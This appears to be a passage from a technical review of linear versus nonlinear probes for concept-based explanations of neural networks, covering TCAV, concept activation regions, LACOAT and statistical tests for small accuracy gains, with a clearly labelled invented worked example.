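The Othello case shows that storage that appears nonlinear can turn out to be linear with better labels, but this may not always happen. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. If the same symbol occurs twice, both copies lie along the same line, one at a much larger scale than the other, so no fixed direction corresponds to "this symbol in second place".

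Evidence from large language models is weaker. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) says that features are almost certainly not all linear, though linear directions approximate many of them well. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) says that evidence for one feature doesn't carry over to another. It lists the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle, among the exceptions to linear representation. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly. It classifies features such as the days of the week as linear but multidimensional.

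This disagreement is partly about words. A circular arrangement also need not make an MLP more accurate than a linear mapper. If the seven days are evenly spaced points on a circle, a linear mapper can identify each day perfectly, because a straight line can separate any one point from the other six. The same mapper would fail on a concept that groups every other day, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Whether the MLP gains anything again depends on the concept the researcher chose.

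A gain is also possible when the network stores every concept as a direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that nonlinear decoding can achieve more than linear decoding even then. The reason is that networks can store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap. Suppose two activations encode three concepts, at most one of which is present at a time:

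| Concept present | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network stores each concept linearly in the usual sense, by adding a fixed vector. Yet no linear mapper can detect the third concept without error, because its point lies exactly halfway between those of the first two. An MLP can, by computing h1 + h2 − ReLU(h1 − h2) − ReLU(h2 − h1), which is 1 for the third concept and 0 in the other cases. The MLP's gain would be real and would come from separating overlapping concepts that the network had each stored as a direction.

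## What gains do nonlinear mappers bring in concept-based explanation?

A concept-based explanation depends on the mapper's weights or its predictions. Two more points of accuracy may or may not change the explanation, depending on how the method uses the mapper.

### Concept activation vectors use only a direction

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018, and many later methods build on them. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A linear mapper, usually a support vector machine (SVM), learns from one layer's activations to tell images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images. An SVM finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between the two sets. Its score for an input is w · h + b, where h is the vector of activations. The weight vector w, which is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped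 side, is the concept activation vector. The method treats it as the direction of "stripes".

To find out whether stripes influence a prediction such as "zebra", the method measures how the network's output changes when the activations move slightly in that direction:

S(x) = w · ∇l(h)

Here l is the part of the network that turns this layer's activations into the probability of "zebra". The gradient ∇l(h) lists how fast that probability rises with each activation. If w is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (0.2, −0.1), S is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04. Since S is positive, moving the activations slightly towards "stripes" makes "zebra" more likely for that image. The TCAV score for the class is the share of zebra images for which S is positive.

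Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so an MLP's extra two points of accuracy don't affect the explanation unless the researcher also replaces w. An MLP has no single w, because its score rises fastest in different directions at different points in activation space. "Towards stripes" could therefore mean one direction for a zebra and another for a tiger.

Linear mappers with similar accuracy can also produce different directions for the same concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the SVM with a simpler linear mapper, FastCAV, which sets w to the average activations of the concept images minus the average of all the images. They trained each mapper on 60 concept images and 60 random ones, and repeated this with 30 sets of random images. The last two columns show the average cosine similarity of the resulting vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions.

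| Network | Accuracy, FastCAV | Accuracy, SVM | Similarity, FastCAV | Similarity, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| ResNet50 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

Both mappers draw flat boundaries on the same activations, yet their accuracies differ by one to three points, and neither is always ahead. Someone who compared an MLP only with the less accurate of the two could therefore find a two-point gain that has nothing to do with nonlinearity. Judging by the similarities, changing only the random images turned the SVM's vector a long way. Because S depends on where that vector points, this instability seems a bigger problem for the method than two missing points of accuracy.

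### Concept activation regions allow several clusters

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, doubt that a network must arrange a concept along one direction. Their example is a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose that, in a layer with two activations, zebras lie near (1, 1), tigers near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one species from the other three, so the network's last layer can classify all four. But the striped animals, tigers and zebras, occupy opposite corners, so no linear mapper can separate them from the lions and cows (the XOR problem).

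Their mapper is an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures how close two activation vectors are:

κ(h, h′) = exp(−γ²‖h − h′‖²)

The kernel is 1 when the two vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. For a new input, the mapper adds up the kernel values between the input's activations and those of the training examples, with positive weights for examples that show the concept and negative weights for those that don't. It then adds a constant and predicts the concept if the total is positive. The activations with a positive total form the concept activation region, which can have several separate parts, such as one around the zebras and one around the tigers.

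Crabbé and van der Schaar tested three networks. One recognised handwritten digits, with concepts such as "loop" and "vertical line". Another separated normal from abnormal heartbeats, with four types of heartbeat as concepts. The third identified 200 species of bird, with 112 visual attributes such as wing colour as concepts. Each mapper learned from 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it. The RBF mapper was substantially more accurate than the linear one on held-out examples, especially in the later layers. The RBF mapper's average accuracy was 93% in the layer before the bird network's output.

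They also ran a permutation test, which retrains a mapper on shuffled labels to see whether its real accuracy could be luck. Nearly all the mappers passed at the 5% level, and the exceptions were in two of the bird network's layers. The test shows whether a mapper beats chance, not whether regions are more accurate than vectors. It was also fairly weak for the bird network, because they used only 25 shuffles per concept. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/26, or 0.038, so about four of the 112 concepts would pass at each layer even if no mapper had learned anything.

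The size of the advantage may be partly due to the choice of concepts. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts for their clear link to the classes that the networks predict. A digit's identity largely determines whether it contains a loop. Once a layer has separated the ten digits, an RBF mapper can learn "loop" by marking out a region around each digit that has one, and it could learn an arbitrary list of digits in the same way. Similarly, if the network has separated the four animal species, the RBF mapper can group zebras with tigers by itself, whether or not the network represents stripes as a shared feature.

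Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the regions do not change under an isometry, a change of coordinates that preserves all distances, such as a rotation. The kernel depends only on distances, so its values stay the same. The SVM's training uses the activations only through those values, so its predictions stay the same too. This property is sensible, but it isn't a reason to prefer regions to vectors, because the flat boundary with the widest margin also rotates with the activations. Linear mappers as a family also pass Lee and Kondor's stricter test, which allows the coordinates to stretch, while RBF mappers fail it because stretching changes the distances and may therefore change the regions.

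### A region score can ignore the rest of the network

A region has no single direction, so Crabbé and van der Schaar needed a replacement for the TCAV score. Their TCAR score is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the concept's region. They calculated how closely each score followed the proportion of images in each class that show the concept according to human annotations:

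| Dataset | Correlation, TCAR (regions) | Correlation, TCAV (vectors) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

They conclude that the networks learned the concepts as intended, even though the vectors suggest otherwise. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because TCAR counts how often the mapper detects a concept in a class, so an accurate mapper will agree with the annotators almost automatically. TCAV measures whether the network's output responds to the concept, which the annotators couldn't have known. If a network recognised crows by their beaks and ignored their black wings, TCAR for "black wings" would still be close to 1, because the score doesn't use any layer after the one whose activations the mapper reads.

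Crabbé and van der Schaar's appendix contains a replacement that does use the later layers:

S(x) = ∇ρ(h) · ∇l(h)

Here ρ(h) is the average closeness of h to the examples with the concept, minus its average closeness to those without it. Its gradient at h points in the direction in which the concept becomes more common around that input. Replacing the RBF kernel with the dot product h · h′ makes the gradient the same everywhere and equal to the difference between the two groups' mean activations, which is FastCAV's direction. This formula would let a researcher check whether a nonlinear mapper's extra accuracy changes the conclusion about the network's output, and it seems a better basis for explanation than TCAR.

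Their main practical demonstration, however, did not need a curved boundary. They trained an MLP on the medical records of men with prostate cancer to predict which of them would die of it, then tested whether its activations separate the five grades that doctors use. With a linear kernel, the mappers were already 90% to 100% accurate. Even this result does not show how much the network computed, because doctors derive the grade from two scores that were among the network's inputs.

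### A 2026 comparison with almost no gain

In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) compared vectors and regions on a network that classifies photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms and streets. They took their concepts from three automatic methods for naming what individual units respond to. Concept Induction reasons over a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories, CLIP-Dissect uses the image–text model CLIP, and the third method uses the language model GPT-4. For each concept, they collected up to 200 images from Google. With 80% of the images, they trained a linear and an RBF mapper on 64 activations, and they tested both on the rest. The last three columns show how many concepts each mapper did better on.

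| Source of the concepts | Linear | RBF | Gain | RBF better | Linear better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction (69) | 91.5% | 91.5% | 0.0 | 29 | 30 | 10 |
| CLIP-Dissect (22) | 91.6% | 92.6% | 1.0 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4 (21) | 87.6% | 88.9% | 1.3 | 14 | 4 | 3 |

On the largest set of concepts, the nonlinear mapper gained nothing on average. Results for individual concepts ranged from a gain of 7 points on "building" to a loss of 10 on "flusher". But a typical test set had only about 80 images, so one image could change the result by more than a point.

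The gain on GPT-4's concepts is harder to dismiss. If the two mappers were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. But that calculation treats the concepts as independent, and the list includes both "kitchen" and "kitchen scene". If the gain is real, the breadth of the concepts may explain it. The RBF mapper's largest gain was 8.5 points on "outdoor urban scene", which covers streets, skyscrapers and building facades, three of the network's own classes. A region can join several classes, as it joins zebras and tigers, so the mapper may be grouping them itself.

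These results also count against Crabbé and van der Schaar's explanation for their large gains. Citing Cover, they suggest that linear mappers perform poorly unless activations greatly outnumber examples. Dalal and colleagues had 64 activations and roughly 320 training images per concept, yet their linear mappers performed about as well as nonlinear ones. The arrangement of the classes behind each concept, or the way the linear mapper was trained, may matter more than the number of activations.

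Small gains can still affect what a researcher concludes. Dalal and colleagues tested whether the three sources differed in how accurately mappers could detect their concepts. With linear mappers, Concept Induction did significantly better than GPT-4 (p = 0.03), but CLIP-Dissect did not (p = 0.08). Switching to RBF mappers changed average accuracy by about a point, and now CLIP-Dissect did significantly better than GPT-4 (p = 0.049), but Concept Induction did not (p = 0.08).

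### Mapping networks turn predictions into logical facts

Other methods use the mapper's yes-or-no predictions and don't need a direction. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained small "mapping networks" to detect concepts from an ontology, a set of concepts connected by logical rules. They tested the method on three networks, here called A, B and C, that each recognised one type of train in simple drawings. By the rules, a type B train is either a passenger train or a long freight train. Suppose network B labels a drawing "type B" and the mappers detect "long train" and "freight train" but not "passenger train". A reasoning program then searches for the smallest set of rules and detected facts that implies the label. The resulting justification is that the train is long and carries freight, so it is a long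 freight train and therefore type B.

A mapper's mistake can directly introduce an error into such a justification, so even small gains in accuracy are worth having. If a justification rests on three concepts and the mappers make independent errors, all three facts will be correct 88% of the time when each mapper is 96% accurate, and 94% of the time when each is 98% accurate.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite considered a linear mapper, which is a single neuron, and an MLP with layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons. For each concept, they trained on 800 images, used 200 more to choose the mapper, and tested on another 1,000. They argue that linear mappers are in general insufficient for human-defined concepts. However, they report only the accuracy of the mapper they chose, so their results don't show how often the MLP was more accurate or by how much. Choosing on 200 images is also unreliable when the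 gain is small, since a difference of two percentage points is four images.

The linear mapper also had enough capacity. Network A supplied 10,480 activations, so the single neuron had 10,481 parameters and the MLP had 104,871. By Cover's result, the single neuron could normally fit any labels on the 800 training examples. Any advantage of the MLP would therefore have to come from the kind of rule it learned.

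Their experiment on relevance gives more evidence of what the networks contributed. They call a concept relevant to a network if, in some situation, knowing that it applies lets one infer the network's output when the other known facts are not enough. Mappers generally detected relevant concepts more accurately than irrelevant ones. For example, "Has a reinforced car" was easier to detect from network A, where it is relevant, than from the other two networks. "Has an open-roof car" was relevant to none of the three, and the mappers could not extract it from any of them, although the roofs are visible in the drawings.

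This is good evidence that the mappers were not simply computing concepts from preserved details of the drawings, since they should then have managed it for irrelevant concepts too. Comparing the same concept across three networks also rules out the explanation that some concepts are just easier. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite offer plausible reasons for the exceptions. For example, "long train" was easy to detect from network C, where it is irrelevant, because most of the trains that network C had to recognise happened to be long. The same design could test whether a gain comes from the mapper's extra capacity. If the MLP beat the single neuron by two points on relevant concepts and by nothing on irrelevant ones, its general capacity would be an unlikely explanation.

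### A two-point gain from a smaller mapper

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite then looked for the activations that each mapper really needed. Their procedure, Input Reduce, starts at the layer nearest the output and trains a mapper on that layer's activations. It ranks the activations by importance, discards the least important 20%, retrains, and repeats. It then adds the next layer's activations to the best set so far and continues backwards through the network, keeping whichever set does best on the validation images. These are six of their twelve results:

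| Concept | Network | Inputs before | Accuracy before | Inputs after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War train | A | 10,480 | 97.19% | 4 | 99.30% |
| Mixed train | C | 10,608 | 94.84% | 14 | 97.50% |
| Rural train | C | 10,608 | 98.20% | 7 | 99.16% |
| Empty train | A | 10,480 | 99.37% | 2 | 99.42% |
| Has a reinforced car | A | 10,480 | 99.50% | 4 | 99.28% |
| Has a freight wagon | A | 10,480 | 93.67% | 453 | 92.63% |

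For "war train", accuracy rose by 2.1 points while the number of inputs fell from 10,480 to 4. The better mapper was either a single neuron with 5 parameters or a 10-5-1 MLP with 111, and the smallest mapper on all the activations has at least 94 times as many parameters as either. The gain can't come from extra capacity or extra information, because the better mapper was smaller and its four inputs were among the original activations. The larger mapper probably picked up chance patterns in thousands of activations that it didn't need.

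If irrelevant inputs lower a linear mapper's accuracy by two points but affect an MLP less, the MLP's higher accuracy will look like evidence of nonlinear information. Selecting inputs for the linear mapper is an easy way to check for this, though it won't always close the accuracy gap. Across all twelve concepts, selection improved accuracy by only 0.3 points on average and lowered it for five.

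De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also covered parts of the drawings with a grey square to see what the mappers responded to, and could make sense of the result in 94% of the images. For instance, the mapper for "passenger car" reacted when the square hid the wagon with a circle in it. This shows that the mappers detect the right thing in the drawing, but a mapper that computed the concept entirely on its own would react the same way. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge that their justifications need not describe how the network reaches its output, and aim instead for plausible reasons that people can understand. The source of a gain hardly matters for that aim, or for a safety monitor.

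### LACOAT's mapper predicts a cluster

In the methods so far, people or an automatic labelling system name the concept before anyone trains the mapper. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, instead let the activations define the concepts. Their method, LACOAT, explains a language model's prediction in four steps:

1. It groups the activations of words in the training data into several hundred clusters. Each cluster counts as a concept. One might contain "trump" and similar words used as verbs, and another might contain family names.
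2. For a new sentence, it finds the words that had the most influence on the prediction.
3. A logistic regression, called ConceptMapper, predicts which cluster each of those words belongs to from its activations.
4. Another language model describes what the input has in common with the words or sentences in that cluster.

To test ConceptMapper, Yu and colleagues trained it on a random 90% of the clustered words and measured how often it found the right cluster for the other 10%. For BERT trained to label parts of speech, with 600 clusters, the accuracies were:

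| Layer | Right cluster ranked first | In the top two | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 99.03% | 99.75% | 99.94% |
| 10 | 92.67% | 97.89% | 99.68% |
| 12 (last) | 84.19% | 94.15% | 99.05% |

In the last layer, the mapper's top prediction was the wrong cluster for about one word in six, but the right one was nearly always among its top five. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how close together the clusters in that layer lie. A more complex mapper therefore has plenty of room to improve, but an improvement would mean something different here.

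The clustering procedure used only the activations, so the activations determine every label and hold no hidden information about the clusters for a larger mapper to uncover. Apart from chance and selection on the test data, a larger mapper could gain accuracy only by following the borders between clusters more closely.

Whether it would gain depends on the shape of those borders. Suppose that every vector belonged to the cluster with the nearest mean. For two clusters with means m1 and m2, the difference between the squared distances is

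‖h − m1‖² − ‖h − m2‖² = 2(m2 − m1) · h + ‖m1‖² − ‖m2‖²

The terms in h² cancel, so the border is flat, and a logistic regression could in principle classify every word correctly. LACOAT's clusters don't follow the nearest-mean rule exactly. Its procedure starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger increases the total spread least. It never undoes a merge, so a vector can end up in a cluster whose mean is not the nearest. Some borders may therefore be curved, and an MLP might fit them better. With many clusters to distinguish, the MLP might also overfit.

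### Human-labelled and clustered concepts

An annotator can decide whether an image shows stripes without seeing the network's activations. Because the label is independent of the network, it makes sense to ask whether the network represents stripes, but the answer can be misleading if the mapper works out the stripes itself. Clustered concepts don't carry this particular risk, because their labels describe the activations themselves.

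For the same reason, an accurate ConceptMapper is not evidence that the network has learned anything. A mapper trained to predict clusters of an untrained network's activations might also be very accurate. In the early layers of a trained network, recognising the word may be nearly enough to predict the cluster, since a word's activations vary little between sentences in those layers.

Naming the clusters again raises the question of what they mean. Yu and colleagues gave a cluster a part-of-speech tag if more than 90% of its words shared that tag, and 87% of the clusters in BERT's last layer qualified. Some of the others mixed tags but still made sense to a reader, such as a cluster that contained both "Swedish" and "Sweden". A more complex ConceptMapper would sort words into the existing clusters more reliably, but it would not make their names more appropriate.

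It also wouldn't show whether the network uses a cluster, which Yu and colleagues tested separately. They took the last-layer vector from which RoBERTa makes its prediction and subtracted the average activation of the cluster that LACOAT had picked. This changed 44% of sentiment predictions and 46% of toxicity predictions, while subtracting random vectors of the same length changed less than 0.2%. Subtracting the average of a different cluster would be a fairer baseline than a random vector. Yu and colleagues note that activations in the higher layers point in similar directions, so the average of almost any cluster may contain a component that the predictions depend on.

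If an MLP raised ConceptMapper's accuracy from 84% to 86%, LACOAT would show the right cluster for two more words in every hundred. That would be a good enough reason to use the MLP, whether or not the network had stored those clusters nonlinearly.

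## How can a small gain be tested for a concept-based explanation?

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks rely on words that occur in both the training and the test sentences. Photographs have no obvious equivalent of a word, so a researcher who wants to test a gain on the concept "striped" must first decide what recurs across images.

### Random labels for things that recur

Units other than words can also receive random labels, as long as they occur in both the training and the test data. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) assigns them to pairs and triples of consecutive words, and Mehrafarin and Konstas assigned them to positions in a chain of reasoning.

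For images, the unit can be an object that appears in several photographs, a scene, or a set of near-duplicates. For each unit, the researcher draws one random label, gives it to all the unit's images, and splits those images between the training and test sets. A mapper can then beat chance on the test images only by recognising the unit.

If few images have a counterpart, scores on the control can vary only slightly. Barz and Denzler found that 891 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate in the training set. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each group counts as "present" or "absent". A mapper that memorises perfectly gets all 891 right and, on average, half of the other 9,109, which is 54.5% overall, while one that memorises nothing gets 50%. Scoring the control only on the 891 images is better, because scores can then range from 50% to 100%.

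The groups given random labels should be ones a mapper could use to learn the real concept, such as species. In the example from Crabbé and van der Schaar, zebras and tigers occupy opposite corners of activation space, and a mapper with a curved boundary can group them together whether or not the network represents stripes. Labelling species at random tests for this. There are six ways to mark two of the four species as having the concept. A linear mapper can learn the four in which the marked species occupy neighbouring corners, and a mapper with a curved boundary can learn all six. For the network that identifies 200 species of bird, a researcher could draw random lists of species, each as long as the list for a real attribute. If the nonlinear mapper's advantage is as large on the random lists as on the real attributes, its ability to group species together is enough to explain the advantage.

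Shuffling the labels image by image can show that the score on the real labels wasn't luck, or reveal a leak of test labels into training. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) did this for mappers on a vision-language model, obtained accuracies between 4.7% and 25.4% depending on the task, and took the low scores as support for its mappers. But a mapper of any capacity would score low on these labels, as with random labels for individual questions, so the test can't show whether a small gain comes from extra capacity.

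### Splitting by group

To find out whether memorising helped, the researcher can keep all images of the same object, scene or group on the same side of the split. *Splytters* (2026), a software library for building harder test sets, gives the example of "scaffold splits" in chemistry, which keep molecules with the same core structure together. If the groups weren't recorded, the researcher can create them by clustering similar images. The clusters shouldn't come from the activations under study, because each network or layer would then get a different test set.

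A group-wise test set contains fewer independent items than its size suggests. *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023) trained mappers to detect idiomatic uses of verb–noun phrases, with 21 phrases for training and seven others for testing. Results on seven phrases depend heavily on which phrases are chosen, so the study also redrew the split many times. A gain of two points also needs to be tested over many splits.

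Even a group-wise split doesn't remove a shortcut that all the groups share, such as a typical background. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show how accurate a linear mapper can be when it relies on such shortcuts. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as cars, they trained a mapper on ResNet-50 and collected images without the object that it wrongly accepted. They then trained a second mapper to tell those mistakes from ordinary images without the object. The second mapper detected the objects with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first, even though none of its training images contained them. A more complex mapper could therefore gain two percentage points on "car" by recognizing roads better rather than cars.

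Their remedy is to replace the background of each test image with a random one. This lowered the ordinary mapper's accuracy from 82.9% to 55.1%, where chance is 50%. The network itself may have handled the pasted images badly because they look unnatural, but two mappers can still be compared on them. One of the study's comparisons shows a gain of the disputed size. On the original images, a linear mapper that uses the same weights at every position scored 84.8%, 1.9 points more than the ordinary one, with far fewer weights. It still led by 2.0 points on the random backgrounds, so typical backgrounds don't explain its advantage.

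### The random-concept test

Concept activation vectors have their own significance test. Even a random set of images yields a vector, which may get a high TCAV score by chance. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, therefore retrain the vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent effect. In one layer, the test rejected a spuriously high score for "dotted" on zebras. *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter, describes a variant that compares the real concept's scores with those of vectors trained on random images in place of the concept.

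The test guards against a result that depends on one lucky batch of random images, but it becomes too easy to pass as the number of runs grows. The t statistic is the distance of the average score from 0.5 divided by the standard error, which shrinks with every run. If the scores average 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten runs give a t of 0.3, which is far from significant, while 500 runs give 2.2, which passes at the 5% level. A researcher can therefore make a negligible effect significant by adding runs, which takes only computing time.

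Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tried the test on concepts that shouldn't matter: colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark". All of them came out significant. They propose a permutation test instead, which counts how often a vector trained on shuffled concept labels scores at least as extremely as the real one. This flagged 5% of the colours and 13% of the textures, and none after a correction for multiple tests. Shuffling labels image by image is appropriate here because the question is whether the score could have arisen by chance. Nobody knows for certain that the network ignores colour when it recognises aprons, so some of the "false" positives may be real effects, but a rate of 100% is hard to explain this way.

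Neither test detects a vector that consistently represents the wrong concept, such as a "car" vector that responds to roads. The tests also don't check whether a result holds when the network is retrained. *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* examined nine combinations of concept and depth in a network that detects atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and trained the network five times from different starting values. Only three of the nine results replicated consistently, and four showed signs of changing direction between trainings.

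More data doesn't always stabilize a TCAV score either. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The variance of the score may not fall at all, because a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of the sensitivity for images where it is near zero. They recommend using many random images for a stable vector, but averaging over several runs of moderate size for a stable score. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, instead propose replacing each image's yes-or-no contribution to the score with a graded one and using all the data for a single vector. Under their assumptions, this can match the average of the separate runs with no more variance.

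The test checks only whether one mapper's direction has a consistent effect on the output. Its main limitation for judging the disputed gain is that it never compares two mappers.

### Splitting clustered concepts by word

LACOAT's concepts are clusters of word activations, so the training and test sets can be split by word. Yu and colleagues dropped words that occurred fewer than five times, sampled up to 20 occurrences of each remaining word, and set aside a random 10% of all occurrences to test ConceptMapper. Practically every test word therefore also appeared in training. Even for a word with only five occurrences, the chance that a test occurrence has no counterpart in training is about one in 10,000, because the other four would all have to land in the test set too.

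The 100% accuracy at BERT's second layer may come only from recognizing those words. This is an inference from how Yu and colleagues split their data, and they did not test it.

One check uses a look-up table, which needs no activations and assigns each word to the cluster that held most of its training occurrences. If the table also comes close to 100% at the second layer, word identity is enough to explain the result. The other check is to hold out every occurrence of a tenth of the words and retrain the mapper. This check has to exclude clusters that contain only held-out words, since no mapper could learn them. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* keeps the comparison between seen and unseen words fair by dividing the training sentences at random into two halves and training on only one, so the words that occur only in the other half are new to the mapper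 but not unusual in any other way.

The same split can test a gain. If an MLP beats logistic regression by two points on the random split but does no better on held-out words, the gain came only from memorizing words. Accuracy on held-out words also matters in practice, because new sentences will contain words that were too rare for the clustering.

### An invented case, from start to finish

The numbers in this example are invented. A network identifies 40 species of animal, and a researcher wants to know whether one of its layers, with 512 activations, represents stripes. There are 10,000 photographs of 400 animals, 25 of each. A random split puts 8,000 photographs in the training set and 2,000 in the test set. A linear mapper with 513 parameters scores 91.0%, and an MLP with 256 hidden units and 131,585 parameters scores 92.5%. They disagree on 110 photographs. The MLP is right on 70 of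 these and the linear mapper on the other 40, so McNemar's statistic is 30²/110, or about 8.2, and p is about 0.004.

That p-value assumes the photographs are independent, but 25 pictures of the same animal are not. If the disagreements came from 22 animals, with five photographs each and the same outcome for all five, the split would be 14 animals to 8, giving a statistic of 1.6 and a p-value of about 0.20. The result is worth following up, but it could still be due to chance.

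The researcher runs five tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Group-wise split.** Train on 320 animals and test on the other 80, which again gives 2,000 test photographs. Count the animals, not the photographs, on which each mapper does better.
2. **Control tasks.** On the original split, give each animal a random label. On the split by animal, give each species a random label, to see whether the MLP is better at joining arbitrary species.
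3. **A smaller nonlinear mapper.** An MLP with four hidden units has 2,057 parameters. Two units can copy the linear mapper's score, which leaves two to bend the boundary.
4. **Random-weights baseline.** Train the linear mapper and the large MLP on an untrained copy of the network.
5. **Intervention.** Take photographs of animals without stripes and change the activations until the large MLP detects stripes, using only changes that leave the linear mapper's score where it was. Run the remaining layers and count how often the network now names a striped species. For comparison, make edits of the same size with an MLP trained on random species labels.

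Tests 3 to 5 use the split by animal. Here are two possible sets of results, with the linear mapper's accuracy before each arrow and the nonlinear mapper's after it:

| Test | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Split by animal | 88.0% → 88.3% | 90.5% → 91.9% |
| Random label per animal | 71% → 90% | 71% → 90% |
| Random label per species | 87.1% → 87.5% | 87.1% → 87.2% |
| Four hidden units | 88.0% → 88.0% | 90.5% → 91.6% |
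| Untrained network | 64.0% → 64.9% | 64.0% → 64.1% |
| Edits that lead to a striped species | 6% (comparison edits: 5%) | 58% (comparison edits: 5%) |

In outcome A, both mappers do worse on new animals, but the MLP loses 4.2 points and the linear mapper loses 3.0. Most of the original gain therefore came from recognising individual animals. The MLP's remaining 0.3-point lead could easily be chance, since the MLP does better on 16 of the new animals and the linear mapper on 14. That lead is also no larger than the MLP's gain on random lists of species. The MLP removes 2.5% of the linear mapper's errors on both the trained and the untrained network. The gain therefore gives no reason to think the layer holds more information about stripes than the linear mapper found.

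In outcome B, the MLP does better on 27 new animals and the linear mapper on 11, which gives a statistic of 6.7 and a p of about 0.01. Four hidden units produce most of the gain, and the gain almost vanishes on the untrained network and on random lists of species. The edits also change what the network predicts, even though the linear mapper can't detect them. These results support the view that training gave the layer usable information about stripes that the linear mapper misses, and that later layers respond to it. Before calling the storage nonlinear, the researcher should try narrower labels, such as zebra-like and tiger-like stripes, because a linear mapper might be able to read each of those.

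The control with random labels for animals gave the same result in both cases. Selectivity on the original split is 20 points for the linear mapper and 2.5 for the MLP, so a researcher who relied on selectivity would have doubted both gains equally.

Results will often be mixed. If the gain survives the new split but is just as large on the untrained network, the MLP is probably computing the stripes label from details of the image. If only the edits fail, the layer contains the information, but there is no evidence that the network uses it.

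### What to report

A researcher who reports a small gain should give both mappers' accuracy and cross-entropy on the same held-out examples, and the number of examples that each mapper alone got right. The researcher should also state how many independent groups the test set contains and whether any of them also occur in training. The report should include the size of each mapper, the number of settings tried for each, and the unit that received random labels in any control task. If the claim covers a kind of network rather than one trained copy, the researcher should repeat the comparison on several trained copies.

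### Which mapper for which purpose

For **detecting a concept**, the best mapper is the one that is most accurate on the inputs it will be used on. In outcome A, the linear mapper is as good as the MLP for new animals. But if the detector will only ever see the same 400 animals, the MLP is the better choice because it has memorized them. Tests with unusual backgrounds are still worthwhile, because a car detector that relies on roads will fail on a car in a field.

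If the explanation is meant to show what a later layer can extract from the activations, the mapper should resemble the computation that follows them. If only a weighted sum and a softmax remain, the mapper should be linear. For activations from earlier layers, a small MLP is a reasonable stand-in for the next layers, provided the report also includes the linear mapper's result and the number of labels each mapper needed.

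Accuracy is a poor guide for **explaining a decision**. Schnoor and colleagues use the mapper's accuracy to judge whether a network encodes a concept, and the sensitivity of the network's output to judge whether it uses the concept. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested colour directions by using them to change which colour three models perceived. Directions taken from trained mappers succeeded 3.7% of the time on two of the models, while directions computed from average activations succeeded at least 84.7% of the time on all three. The two methods used different images to find the directions, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

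The measure of sensitivity matters as well. TCAV uses the gradient, which describes only very small changes. Pfau and colleagues instead move the activations a fixed distance α along the concept vector v, scaled to length 1, and measure the change in the output:

l(h + αv) − l(h)

They tested this on a network that detects cancer in tissue images, where they could alter the contrast and observe the true effect on each prediction. Their measure correctly ordered 92% of image pairs by sensitivity to contrast, compared with 45% for TCAV's measure.

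A direction computed from average activations, tested with a step of this kind, is therefore a sensible starting point for an explanation. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also recommend averages when concept examples are scarce, and trained linear mappers when they are plentiful. A nonlinear mapper is worth using if its edits change the network's decisions more reliably than edits of the same size along the linear direction.
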